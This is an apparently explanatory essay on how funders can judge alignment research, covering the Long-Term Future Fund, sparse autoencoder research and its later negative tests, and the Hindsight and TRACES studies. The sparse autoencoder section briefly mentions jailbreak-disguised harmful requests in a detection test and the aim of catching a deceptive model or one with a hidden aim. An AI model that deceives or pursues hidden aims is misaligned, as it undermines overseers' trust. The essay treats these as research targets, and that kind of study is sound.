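One of the fund's managers explained that grantees send a progress report every six months and that their agreements allow the fund to reclaim the money in some circumstances. The manager was reluctant to reclaim money over poor progress unless both sides had agreed beforehand on what good progress would be. In this case the manager believed that the developer had put in the promised hours. The fund did not pay the $100,000 in stages, but for a similar grant today it would probably try to tie payments to concrete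 criteria. Agreeing on these criteria, however, could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application.

Paying a grant in two halves, with a review at the midpoint, is more worthwhile for larger grants. Suppose the fund pays $100,000 this way, 60% of such projects fail, and half the failures are obvious by the midpoint. The fund then saves $50,000 on three grants in ten, an average of $15,000 per grant, for perhaps an extra day or two of a grantmaker's time. On a $13,000 salary grant, the same effort saves about $2,000, and the grantee faces the possibility of losing half the money.

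Milestones also let the funder make a second decision using early results, which turns part of the grant into exploration. They work best when both sides can easily recognise the product. A studio can promise a playable prototype by March, but someone trying to define agency mathematically can promise only a draft, and receiving it will not show whether the definition is any good.

Following up on old grants also takes time. One member of the fund said nobody on the team had enough of it, and planned instead to study a grantee's earlier results when the grantee applied again. Having a real decision to make would then encourage careful work. But this method gives a distorted picture of the fund's record. People whose projects went badly may not apply again, and those whose projects went very well may have moved on to larger funders. The fund would mostly study the grants in between, and could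 miss both the mistakes it might repeat and the successes that were supposed to justify its approach.

Another manager told donors not to expect an analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's, whose average grant is more than a hundred times as large. That is a good reason not to study each grant in depth, but it doesn't rule out a brief look at all of them. At one working day per grant, one person could review all 820 in a little under four years. A commenter suggested spending about 2% of the fund's money on outside evaluation, which would have come to about $700,000 over the fund's lifetime. In response to Sempere's review, the head of EA Funds had suggested a cheaper scheme that would pay $2,000 for any evaluation that got enough votes on the effective altruism movement's forum, whatever its findings. They admitted that people could game this scheme. It would also reward popular evaluations whether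 or not they were accurate.

In 2024 a manager said the fund had commissioned some retrospective evaluation but had been unhappy with the results. The manager did not explain what was wrong with them, and thought that finding a better approach should be a priority for the second half of the year.

### Written criteria

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied the US Congress, argued in 2025 that AI safety funders had no working way to learn from their grants. Five of these funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund, had turned his organisation down and it had ceased operations, so he was not a neutral critic. He was writing mainly about policy work, but much of his argument applies equally to alignment research.

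Green-Lowe wrote that a funder fighting malaria can see which of its grants helped and gradually learn which ways of choosing grants work best. He thought AI safety funders could not improve in this way, however diligent they were, because citations and other researchers' praise had little to do with whether a paper made the world safer.

A reader objected that political campaigns can be tracked in much more detail than this. Green-Lowe agreed that he had spoken too loosely. He meant that funders have to make a deliberate effort to measure such work, and he suggested counting meetings with politicians, favourable press coverage and changes to bills. These are early measures too, but a change to a bill is at least close to what a lobbying group is trying to achieve, and alignment research often has no equivalent.

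He mainly proposed that funders publish written criteria and score each application against them. For five years he had helped run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 US counties. In those competitions, an applicant might earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and 2 for raising their incomes. Under his proposal, funders could still overrule the total score but would have to write down why. He thought this would make it harder for them to favour work simply because it was familiar. He estimated that Open Philanthropy could develop such criteria for about half a percent of what it gave to AI governance, or at least $600,000 a year. For the Long-Term Future Fund, the same share would have been about $20,000.

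Grantmakers gave Green-Lowe several reasons for not doing this. One feared that applicants would try to raise their scores by, for instance, arranging hundreds of meetings with unimportant congressional staff. Green-Lowe replied that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any well-functioning fund had formal criteria, and said that this one deliberately employed people with different principles. Green-Lowe had examples of foundations that use such criteria. Another grantmaker at the fund had once suggested comparing projects by "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but had since decided that such estimates were too difficult and that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement.

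Written criteria would make a funder's decisions more consistent and easier for applicants to understand, but the funder would still lack feedback. The homelessness scores worked because getting homeless people into apartments was most of the programme's purpose. If a funder wrongly believes that citations indicate valuable alignment research and gives them 8 points, scoring will only make it apply that mistake more consistently.

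Funders can learn more from scores if somebody later compares them with results. The Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average was above a threshold, usually between 2 and 2.5 and later 2.9. In principle, the managers could have checked whether grants that scored 4 turned out better than those that scored 3. But a single number combines the chance of success with the value of success, so a project likely to achieve something modest can get the same score as one with a small chance of achieving something much larger. A forecast of a specific result by a specific date would be easier to check, even if that result were only a step towards the real goal.

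### The fund's closure

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's managers gave other reasons for stepping down in 2026: more funders now make grants of this kind, the managers had other valuable work to do, and some of the grants they found most exciting created legal difficulties. The fund's lead also argued that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop deep views, because grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing technical work. The fund had therefore relied largely on people who did such work for most of the week. If that was the right policy, the managers probably learned much of what they knew from their own jobs, and less from the grants than funders usually suppose.

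According to the announcement, the fund's record was mostly due to the judgement of particular people, so the new team at EA Funds chose a new name, the Transformative AI Fund, rather than inherit a reputation it had not earned. The former lead, Caleb Parikh, will advise the new fund. But if what the managers learned from 820 grants exists mainly as their judgement, it is harder to pass on than a written record of what they expected of each grant and what came of it.

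The new team plans to be more open. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, it will publish regular reports, quarterly at first, that include an impact assessment. The team asks donors to judge the fund by these reports, the first of which is due before the end of 2026. By then the fund will be able to report how quickly it answers applicants and whom it has supported, but hardly any of its grantees will have had time to finish anything.

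The old managers are spending up to three-quarters of the remaining money, about $2.8 million, on existing applications and through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka recently started. Evaluators on the platform rank projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give them. If Lightcone keeps the rankings and somebody later finds out what the projects achieved, funders could eventually check how well each evaluator's favourites had done, including those that only other donors paid for. The Long-Term Future Fund's averaged scores tended to hide this evidence about individual evaluators.

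## Sparse autoencoders: early measures and later tests

The Long-Term Future Fund also supported some of the first research on sparse autoencoders, tools for working out what the numbers inside a language model represent. Interest in them grew quickly in 2023 and 2024, when progress was easy to count. In early 2025, researchers began publishing tests of whether the autoencoders were useful, so a funder can compare the early measures with later evidence, which is rarely possible in alignment research.

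### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, called activations, which each layer then revises. Researchers want to know what each number stands for, but a single number usually responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model represents more concepts than it has numbers. It can do this by giving each concept its own pattern across many numbers, as long as only a few concepts are present in any one piece of text.

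A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simple network that tries to undo this mixing. It converts the activations, x, into a much longer list, z, in which almost every entry is zero. It then rebuilds an approximation of the activations, x̂, by adding together one fixed pattern for each entry that isn't zero. Each position in the long list is called a feature. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of

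‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the sizes of the entries in z and multiplies the total by λ, a number the researcher chooses. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries.

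Sparse autoencoders learn to rebuild a model's activations from a few pieces, called features. This objective doesn't refer to meaning, but researchers hope that the best way to meet it is to use the same pieces the model uses. To label a feature, they look for what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. There are far too many features to do this by hand, so they have a language model write the labels. They then check whether a model can predict from a label which other texts will activate the feature. The share of correct predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

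### Progress that was easy to count

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a small, single-layer language model. Anthropic reported that they had broken a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Some features had clear meanings, such as Arabic text or DNA sequences. By May 2024, Anthropic had trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. It turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge whatever the question. In *Gemma Scope* (August 2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released a free collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, so that researchers outside the large companies would not have to train their own.

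A funder following this work could see falling reconstruction errors, good interpretability scores, and ever larger models and feature counts. But the number of features is a poor measure of discovery, because researchers choose the autoencoder's size before training it. Researchers later found that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each one lists the model's real concepts.

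### Two small grants that changed direction

Manifund is a website that gives individuals budgets for making grants. In July 2023 it gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, a website built by former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, and $25,000 to Joseph Bloom for six months of independent research. Neuronpedia was then an online game in which players guessed what individual neurons responded to, and Bloom was studying models that navigate simple grid worlds, so neither grant was for sparse autoencoders.

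Austin Chen, who made the Neuronpedia grant, gave his reasons in the comments on Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. He felt most confident judging web apps, thought the site was polished, and said Lin had a long record of releasing useful apps. He had little sense of whether the game would help AI safety.

Bloom told Manifund in a progress report that his original project had gone more slowly than expected and might be redundant. With his funders' consent, he had switched to sparse autoencoders, which he compared to DNA sequencing in cell biology. He and Lin put his features on Neuronpedia, and Lin soon stopped working on the game to build tools for researchers.

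The Long-Term Future Fund had a similar experience with Logan Smith, whom it gave $40,000 every six months, nominally to build language-model tools that would help alignment researchers with feedback and writing. Smith's team instead published some of the first results on sparse autoencoders in language models. A funder who checked only whether these grantees finished what they proposed would have been disappointed by Bloom's grant and missed what it led to.

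In a 2026 fundraising post, Manifund listed the two grants among its greatest successes. Bloom had released SAE Lens, a widely used software library, and had worked with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope. Bloom now leads model transparency work at the UK AI Security Institute. Researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic use Neuronpedia, which later attracted four more funders. Chen called the Neuronpedia grant one of his "most prescient".

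The adoption of Neuronpedia and SAE Lens shows that Lin and Bloom built good tools, which is roughly what Chen had bet on, and adoption is harder to fake than a favourable opinion. But it is weak evidence about the value of the research people did with the tools, because researchers adopt tools for studying a popular method whether or not the method works. If too many people were working on sparse autoencoders in 2024, the excess would have raised the number of users and looked like a success.

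Manifund appealed to hits-based giving to argue that a few successes are enough to show its grants are worthwhile. That reasoning is sound if someone knows what the successes are worth. Manifund's main example was a $143,000 grant to Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution. Resolution then received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treated its grant like an investor's early stake and calculated that it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than all the money it had ever given out this way. That figure measures how much Coefficient Giving was willing to pay, and Coefficient Giving has to judge alignment research with the same limited evidence as everyone else.

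### Tests against simpler methods

If a feature corresponds to a concept, it should help with tasks that involve the concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this with probes, which are classifiers that use a model's activations to predict something about its input text. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether a named athlete played basketball. For each task, they trained five ordinary kinds of probe on the raw activations, and other probes on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

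With so many tasks and variants, some autoencoder probes were bound to perform best by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitated a practitioner who has to choose a method before seeing the final results. They picked the best method for each task using one set of examples and tested it on another, both with and without autoencoder probes among the options. When training data was plentiful, they picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly worse with autoencoder probes among the options than without them.

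The researchers had expected autoencoders to do better in harder conditions, where an ordinary probe might rely on irrelevant details. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, or mislabeled up to half of the examples. Autoencoders did not help on average in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language, autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary ones.

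Some early successes also shrank when the researchers improved the ordinary probes used for comparison. Autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks, and on 19.6% when they combined features from all the words in a text. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could combine words too.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope, chose a test closer to safety work. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious tasks such as catching a deceptive model, they should already make something new possible. They tested whether autoencoder features could help detect harmful requests unlike those in the training set. That set contained about 4,000 requests, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's refusals. The test set of about 3,850 requests used different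 sources and jailbreaks. Both sets also included innocent requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. Those with about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when Smith and colleagues gave them the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent.

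The team decided to give this research a lower priority, and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. Its own result alone would not have changed its plans, but other groups had found that simpler methods did as well or better at removing dangerous knowledge from models and at steering (changing a model's internal activity so that it writes about a chosen concept). The team was worried that so few studies showed autoencoders beating a good alternative.

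These negative results were not fully independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind test and the study of 113 tasks, and at least three of the projects used Gemma models, though Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main results on Meta's Llama. But the researchers had reasons to hope for a different answer. Nanda had personally directed money to autoencoder projects through Manifund, including $55,000 for one researcher to improve the method. People seldom look for reasons to reject work they have funded, so his negative findings deserve more weight than a rival's would.

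### What the scores were measuring

Other researchers later tested the early measures. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had found that interpretability scores were clearly higher for a trained one-layer model than for one with random weights, which has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made the same comparison on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The gap narrowed as the models grew, until the scores were often similar. Features from random models tended to respond to only one or a few particular words, while those from trained models became more varied in deeper layers, but the scores did not capture this difference. Anyone who had relied on the 2023 result would have been assuming that a finding from a very small model held for much larger ones.

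Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. Their partly random versions scored almost as well as fully trained ones on four standard measures:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Quality of reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
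| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random versions differed in how much training could change them. In the version that came closest overall, training could adjust each feature's pattern as long as it stayed fairly near its random starting point. Korznikov and colleagues let a pattern turn by up to 37 degrees, so training could still change it considerably. When they froze the patterns completely, reconstruction quality fell to 0.58. The comparison shows that good scores require much less learning than people had assumed, but it doesn't show that training achieves nothing.

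Their other experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were common and others rare, as in real models, three of the four leading designs recovered 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four had the same reconstruction score, accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations, so a researcher comparing them on that score would not have known that TopK found about five times as many real features as the others. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none. Korznikov and colleagues said their results were a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not a verdict on the method.

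A high interpretability score is also a weak guide to usefulness. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 autoencoders and compared their interpretability scores with how well they steered a model. The rank correlation was about 0.30, which means that the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship disappeared when the researchers looked only at the features that were best for steering.

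By then researchers had gathered the usual measures into a standard benchmark, SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of them and advised against using two. One of those two starts with a classifier trained on data in which, for example, all the doctors are men, so it confuses profession with sex. The tester switches off the features most associated with sex and records how much of the confusion disappears. Chanin tried this on artificial data for which he could construct a perfect autoencoder, and it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. At some settings, autoencoders scored worse the longer he trained them.

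The most reliable measure Chanin tested was based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, but even it distinguished poorly between variants of the same design. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best in each of three training runs. If a team ran one of those benchmarks once and published the best variant, its result would mostly reflect chance.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people try to score well on it. In the $200,000 example, the early sign appeared for 60% of good projects and 40% of bad ones. Suppose grantees learn that the funder rewards this sign, and half of those whose projects would have lacked it find a way to produce it. Then 80% of good projects and 70% of bad ones have it, and the likelihood ratio drops from 1.5 to 1.14. With three independent signs of this kind, the combined ratio falls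 from about 3.4 to 1.5.

The absence of the sign is as informative as before. Good projects were two-thirds as likely as bad ones to lack the sign (40% against 60%), and they still are (20% against 30%). But half as many projects now lack it, so the funder gets this evidence against a project less often.

Interpretability scores were a poor measure of sparse autoencoders from the start, because random models could produce good scores without anyone trying to make them do so. The reconstruction measures fit Goodhart's law better. Researchers competed to reduce the error for a given number of active features, and newer designs did reduce it, but Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant improvement on their tasks. Smith and colleagues advised the field to spend much less effort on this trade-off and more on understanding why autoencoders fail in use.

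### The case for keeping autoencoders

In *Position*, a paper accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2026, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argued that the negative tests had concentrated on the wrong kind of task. When researchers want to detect harmful requests or make a model talk about a particular bridge, they already have a concept in mind. Simple methods work well for this, since researchers can train a probe on examples or just ask the model to mention the bridge. Peng and colleagues think autoencoders are most useful when researchers don't know which concept to look for, because autoencoders provide a long but manageable list of candidates.

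They gave several examples from 2025. Movva and other researchers trained an autoencoder on news headlines, picked out the features that predicted how much attention a headline got, and turned those features' labels into hypotheses. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from rival methods, and human raters found them more helpful. A similar study of the human ratings used to train chatbots found that raters often preferred toxic answers. Other researchers have applied autoencoders to models of proteins to suggest which structural features make a protein stable at high temperatures.

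Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a close relative of sparse autoencoders to study how a model writes rhyming couplets. After the model wrote a first line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before it began the second line. Experiments that altered the features confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme.

Mistakes matter less in this kind of work. A feature that misses half of the relevant headlines is a bad detector, but it can still lead the researcher to the right hypothesis, which they then check directly against the headlines.

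Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after seeing which tests had succeeded, so it was bound to fit them fairly well, but the fit isn't perfect. Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoders to find mislabelled examples and misleading patterns in their datasets, which is a form of discovery, and found the same problems with simpler methods once they knew how to look. Smith and colleagues used autoencoders to quickly find formatting differences that gave away which requests were harmful and which were harmless, and they too thought they could plausibly have found these another way, given more time. The advantage of autoencoders may often be speed, which can still be worth funding.

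The distinction's importance for safety depends on what people need autoencoders for. A company that wants to screen out harmful requests knows what it is looking for, and a linear probe works better and costs less. An auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden aim may not know what it is, so a list of candidates from an autoencoder could help.

The 2025 tests may also have put people off too quickly. Smith and colleagues wrote that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one, and left open a return to the research. Some flaws have since proved at least partly fixable. Wang and colleagues chose features by how much they change a model's next word, which improved steering by 52.5% over the best earlier way of choosing them. Google also kept releasing tools. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes *Gemma Scope 2*, which came out in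 2025 and covers all the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. Many groups still use autoencoders, so if the negative verdict was wrong, somebody is likely to discover it. When a small alignment agenda loses its only funder, there are rarely other groups still working on it who could discover such a mistake.

### What a funder could have concluded, and when

In 2024 a funder had good reasons to support sparse autoencoders but little basis for confidence that they would be useful. Nobody had shown that they regularly beat simple alternatives, and Bloom had already asked in his progress report whether a method that favours sparse features would find a model's "true" concepts. The Long-Term Future Fund's 2024 report on grants made between May 2023 and March 2024, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, included Zhang's impression that research on sparse autoencoders, by independent researchers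 and by Anthropic, was among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. Zhang admitted to not being an expert. A senior researcher who saw a draft objected strongly, but only because Anthropic's work seemed to deserve much more of the credit than the work of the fund's grantees. For the next grant, whether the method was better than a linear probe was a more important question than who had advanced it.

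A comparison of this kind was therefore probably the most valuable thing to fund in 2024. It needed no new theory, and Gemma Scope had made the autoencoders freely available. A funder considering several large grants for better autoencoders could have paid for the comparison first and made the other grants depend on the result.

By the spring of 2025, funders had enough evidence to stop paying for general improvements to sparse autoencoders and to move some of that money to linear probes and to work on the specific flaws researchers had identified. Ending all funding for sparse autoencoders was not yet justified, because most of the tests covered only one kind of use.

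Funders now know more about the measures than about sparse autoencoders themselves. They should give little weight to an interpretability score unless the applicant also reports a random baseline's score. Proposals to use autoencoders for discovery are worth considering if they include a comparison with the simplest method that might find the same thing in the same time. There is also a good case for funding better benchmarks, because without them researchers can't tell which small improvements are real.

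### What the grants achieved

A funder's verdict on the two Manifund grants depends on which question it asks. The easiest question is whether the grantees delivered their tools. They did, and Lin later publicly released the code and four terabytes of data (*Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, 2025). A funder can usually answer this question within a year or two, and in doing so learns something about the grantee's ability that will help it judge the next application.

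Sparse autoencoders have so far mostly failed at detecting and steering known concepts, but they tentatively appear useful for discovering unknown ones. Lin and Bloom's grants would have looked the same in 2024 even if they had built excellent tools for a method that turned out to be useless.

The hardest question is whether the grants taught the field anything it would not have learned anyway. Anthropic would almost certainly have published its results without any of them. Lin had already built a working demo when Chen paid him $2,500 for it, and another funder approved $25,000 in the same period. When the money ran out in early 2024, Lin covered the costs himself. Manifund has a stronger claim to have made a difference in Bloom's case, because its grant paid for six months of his time.

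The tools helped other researchers find the method's faults. For the test on unfamiliar texts, Kantamneni and colleagues chose an autoencoder whose features already had labels on Neuronpedia. Bloom and Lin helped create SAEBench. They also formed Decode Research with Curt Tigges, and Chanin, who audited SAEBench, works there. A funder who asked only whether the method had succeeded would miss this contribution. But Google DeepMind could probably have run its own tests without these tools, so the grants may have brought the negative results forward by a few months at most.

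Learning of negative results even a few months earlier can be worth a lot. Suppose the field was spending $10 million a year on sparse autoencoders, the negative results moved half of it elsewhere, and the money did 20% more good there. Getting the results a year earlier would then be worth $1 million, and getting them three months earlier would be worth $250,000, about nine times what the two grants cost. The grants would have paid for themselves by bringing the results forward ten days. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a grant can be good value by helping people abandon an idea sooner.

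### Why a test came so soon

Researchers published serious tests of sparse autoencoders within about a year and a half of Anthropic's first paper on them. This was possible so soon because the autoencoders worked on existing models, and the claims made for them implied that they should help with tasks whose answers were known. Researchers could also compare them with well-understood methods that needed little compute. Google had released both the models and the autoencoders, so a small team could run the comparison without asking permission. Several of the people best placed to run it had worked on autoencoders themselves and were willing to publish a disappointing result.

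Conceptual agendas, which people can assess mainly by argument, often lack all of these advantages except perhaps the last. Smith and colleagues assumed that a method with a great future should be able to do something useful now. That is reasonable for a tool but would be unfair to a mathematical theory of agency, which might be correct and important for decades before anyone could use it. A funder who demanded early usefulness would reject good theories of this kind along with bad ones.

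Artificial cases with known answers don't solve the problem either. Korznikov and colleagues could count how many features an autoencoder recovered because they had created the features themselves. To test a definition of agency this way, someone would have to build a set of systems and decide beforehand which were agents, and people who disagree about the definition would disagree about that too.

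## Project Hindsight, TRACES and novel papers: how the length of the wait changes the verdict

Research that nobody can use for decades looks worthless for most of that time. Whether it ever gets credit also depends on how far back people look when they trace the origins of a useful invention. In the 1960s, two US government agencies traced such origins and reached nearly opposite conclusions. A later study of more than 600,000 scientific papers measured how judgments of unusual work change with the number of years one waits.

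### Twenty weapons and 710 events

In 1965 the US Defense Department set up Project Hindsight to find out what it had gained from its spending on research. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other pieces of equipment, including missiles, sea mines, a howitzer and a cargo aircraft. The teams looked for what was new in each compared with the equipment it replaced, then interviewed people and searched old files until they found who first had each idea.

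The teams counted "events", each a new idea and the work that tested whether it was feasible. One component might depend on a single event or a long chain of them. The teams documented 710 events, which they thought was a third to a half of what a fuller search would have found. They generally went back no further than 1945, but accepted some scientific events from as early as 1935. Even so, they classed 91% of the events as technology and only 9% as science. Two events, about 0.3% of the total, came from undirected basic research, which scientists do to extend knowledge rather than to solve a sponsor's problem.

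The median scientific event had cost about $60,000 and the median technological one about $45,000. Colonel Raymond Isenson, who directed the project, tentatively suggested that if the only aim was knowledge for use in weapons, the budget for mathematics and physical science might be about a tenth of the budget for weapons technology. But this figure depends on how far back the teams looked. If an earlier cut-off had doubled the number of scientific events, the same reasoning would have roughly doubled the science budget.

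Isenson also checked whether different investigators would get the same results. Two teams studied the same torpedo separately. One documented almost 40% more events than the other, and its list included about 90% of the other team's events. Both found much the same pattern of costs, funders and research organisations. This is good evidence that the method was consistent, but both teams used the same cut-off and definitions, so it isn't evidence that those were right.

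### The reply from the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation pays for much of the undirected research that had come out so badly in Hindsight's early results, and it answered with its own study. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES, followed five innovations back to their origins: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in electronics) and matrix isolation, a way of trapping molecules in a frozen gas so that chemists can study them.

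The investigators classed about 70% of the key events as non-mission research, meaning work done to understand something, without special regard for its use. All five innovations began with such research. About 30% of it was complete 30 years before the innovation appeared, and 70% was complete 20 years before.

The obvious explanation is that the Hindsight teams didn't look back far enough, and their own evidence gives this some support. Basic research directed at a specific problem took about nine years from conception to use in a weapon, but some undirected research took 20 years or more. For the Hound Dog missile, whose development began in 1956, the investigators looked back about 11 years for technology and at most 21 for science.

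We can test this explanation with TRACES's own figures. Of every 100 TRACES events, 70 were non-mission research. If the investigators had counted only events from the 20 years before the innovation, 21 of those 70 would remain. Between 19 and 30 of the other 30 would also remain, since 62% of the mission-oriented research fell within those 20 years and development work mostly comes late. Non-mission research would still make up 41–53% of the total. With a ten-year window, it would make up 26–48%.

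A shorter window would therefore have reduced the share considerably, but it would still have been above the 9% that Hindsight attributed to science as a whole, and far above 0.3%. Most of the disagreement must have come from other differences between the studies.

### Different cases, definitions and sponsors

The Hindsight teams compared each weapon with its predecessor, which left out everything the two had in common. Two generations of radar both depend on Maxwell's equations, for example, so the equations do not count as a contribution to the newer one. That rule is sensible for a department that wants to know what its recent spending achieved. TRACES covered new kinds of invention and followed each only until it was introduced, before engineers had spent years improving it. Science probably matters more to a new invention, such as the first video recorder, than to an improved version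 of an old one, such as a better howitzer.

The two studies also defined their categories differently. Suppose a physicist studies how crystals conduct electricity because engineers need better amplifiers, but has no device in mind. Under Hindsight's definition this is directed research, because it responds to a recognised problem. Under TRACES's definition, mission-oriented research had to serve a specific application, so the same work could easily count as non-mission.

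Each study also favoured the kind of research that its sponsor paid for. The Defense Department had directly funded 85% of Hindsight's events, and defence contractors another 9%, although the department paid for only an estimated 55–65% of the country's research. Isenson concluded that the department could not rely on others to produce the knowledge it needed. But research commissioned for weapons is likely to be used in weapons. The sponsors' interests don't show that either study was wrong, but each would have been more persuasive if it had gone against its sponsor.

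TRACES was arguably the weaker study. It covered a quarter as many cases as Hindsight, and they seem to have been chosen because science had led to a product. A different team classified the events for each innovation, with much discretion and less detailed rules than Hindsight's. In Hindsight's defence, its events also became scarcer towards the early end of its window. If the cut-off had hidden many earlier events, one might expect the number to rise there instead.

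This last argument is not decisive. About 40% of the non-mission research in TRACES took place 20 to 30 years before the innovation, and only 15% took place 10 to 20 years before it. A count could therefore fall as investigators worked back towards a 20-year cut-off and rise again beyond it. People also forget where old ideas came from, which would make early events look scarcer than they were.

Lengthening the window creates another problem, because almost any invention depends on science if one goes back far enough. Isenson noted that engineers constantly used Newton's laws. A 300-year window would give Newton some of the credit for the Minuteman missile, but this would not help a funder predict what the next physics grant will achieve. For the same reason, TRACES is better evidence that old research mattered than that similar new research will matter.

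### Counting the transistor once

Hindsight gave every event the same weight, including the invention of the transistor. Isenson defended this by arguing that a transistor would be little use in a missile's guidance computer if the other parts were still large, heavy or unreliable. Because the computer needed all its parts, he treated all the advances that a weapon used as essentially equal in value.

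Kreilkamp, a philosopher who worked at the foundation, criticised this part of the method. Isenson's argument shows that a single weapon may need every one of its parts, but a funder also has to ask how soon somebody else would have supplied a missing part and how many other things could use it. Isenson's findings suggest the transistor was exceptional. He listed it among the advances that mattered most because so many weapons relied on them. He also found only two cases in which engineers had learned a fundamentally new way to do something from recent science, one involving transistors and similar devices and the other a type of battery.

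One exceptional event can change the result substantially. About 64 of the 710 events were scientific. If one of them was worth as much as 500 ordinary events, science produced 47% of the total value instead of 9%. Counting successes hides differences of this size, as it did with the Long-Term Future Fund's grants.

Both studies also began with successful products and worked backwards, so they can show what kinds of research those products used, but not how often each kind succeeds. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering reported, for instance, that several important contributions came from researchers whose peers had doubted their approach. In every case sampled, the researcher broke away from the group and found new funding. At least four of the ideas eventually became dominant technologies, and Isenson thought a reasonable test of cost-effectiveness would probably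 have stopped them. He recommended that researchers in every field have several possible sources of money.

That is encouraging evidence for anyone who makes speculative grants, but it doesn't show how many researchers broke away from their peers in total. Four successes out of six attempts would support such grants more strongly than four out of six hundred. Isenson's finding that researchers typically started work within days of having an idea has the same problem. He inferred that laboratories need money they can spend without lengthy review, but researchers whose ideas came to nothing may have started just as quickly.

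### Following every paper forwards

A study can avoid this problem by following all the research from a given year forwards, including the failures. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, did this with 661,643 papers published in 2001, counting the citations each received over the next 15 years.

They measured novelty by looking at which journals each paper cited. If a paper cited two journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together, they counted this as a new combination. They gave more weight to combinations of journals from distant parts of science:

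novelty = sum of (1 − similarity) over all new pairs

Two journals are similar to the extent that papers tend to cite them alongside the same other journals. A new pair adds almost nothing to the score if this overlap is almost complete, and nearly 1 if there is hardly any. To leave out trivial combinations, they ignored the less-cited half of all journals and counted a pair only if another paper reused it within three years.

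One of their examples is a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann, who put a fine slicing machine inside an electron microscope to photograph a block of brain tissue layer by layer. The paper cited 19 journals, which makes 171 possible pairs. Nine of these pairs were new, all linking a materials science journal with biology journals, and they gave the paper a score of 5.79. The paper helped revive hopes of mapping the brain's connections, but it did not join the most-cited 1% of biology papers until 2012.

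About 89% of the 2001 papers made no new combinations. Wang and colleagues called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field, and moderately novel if it made at least one new combination but scored lower. They then compared each group with the papers that made none, allowing for differences in field, number of authors and number of references. The table gives the odds that a paper was among the most-cited 1% in its field:

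| Years of citations counted | Highly novel papers | Moderately novel papers |
|---|---|---|
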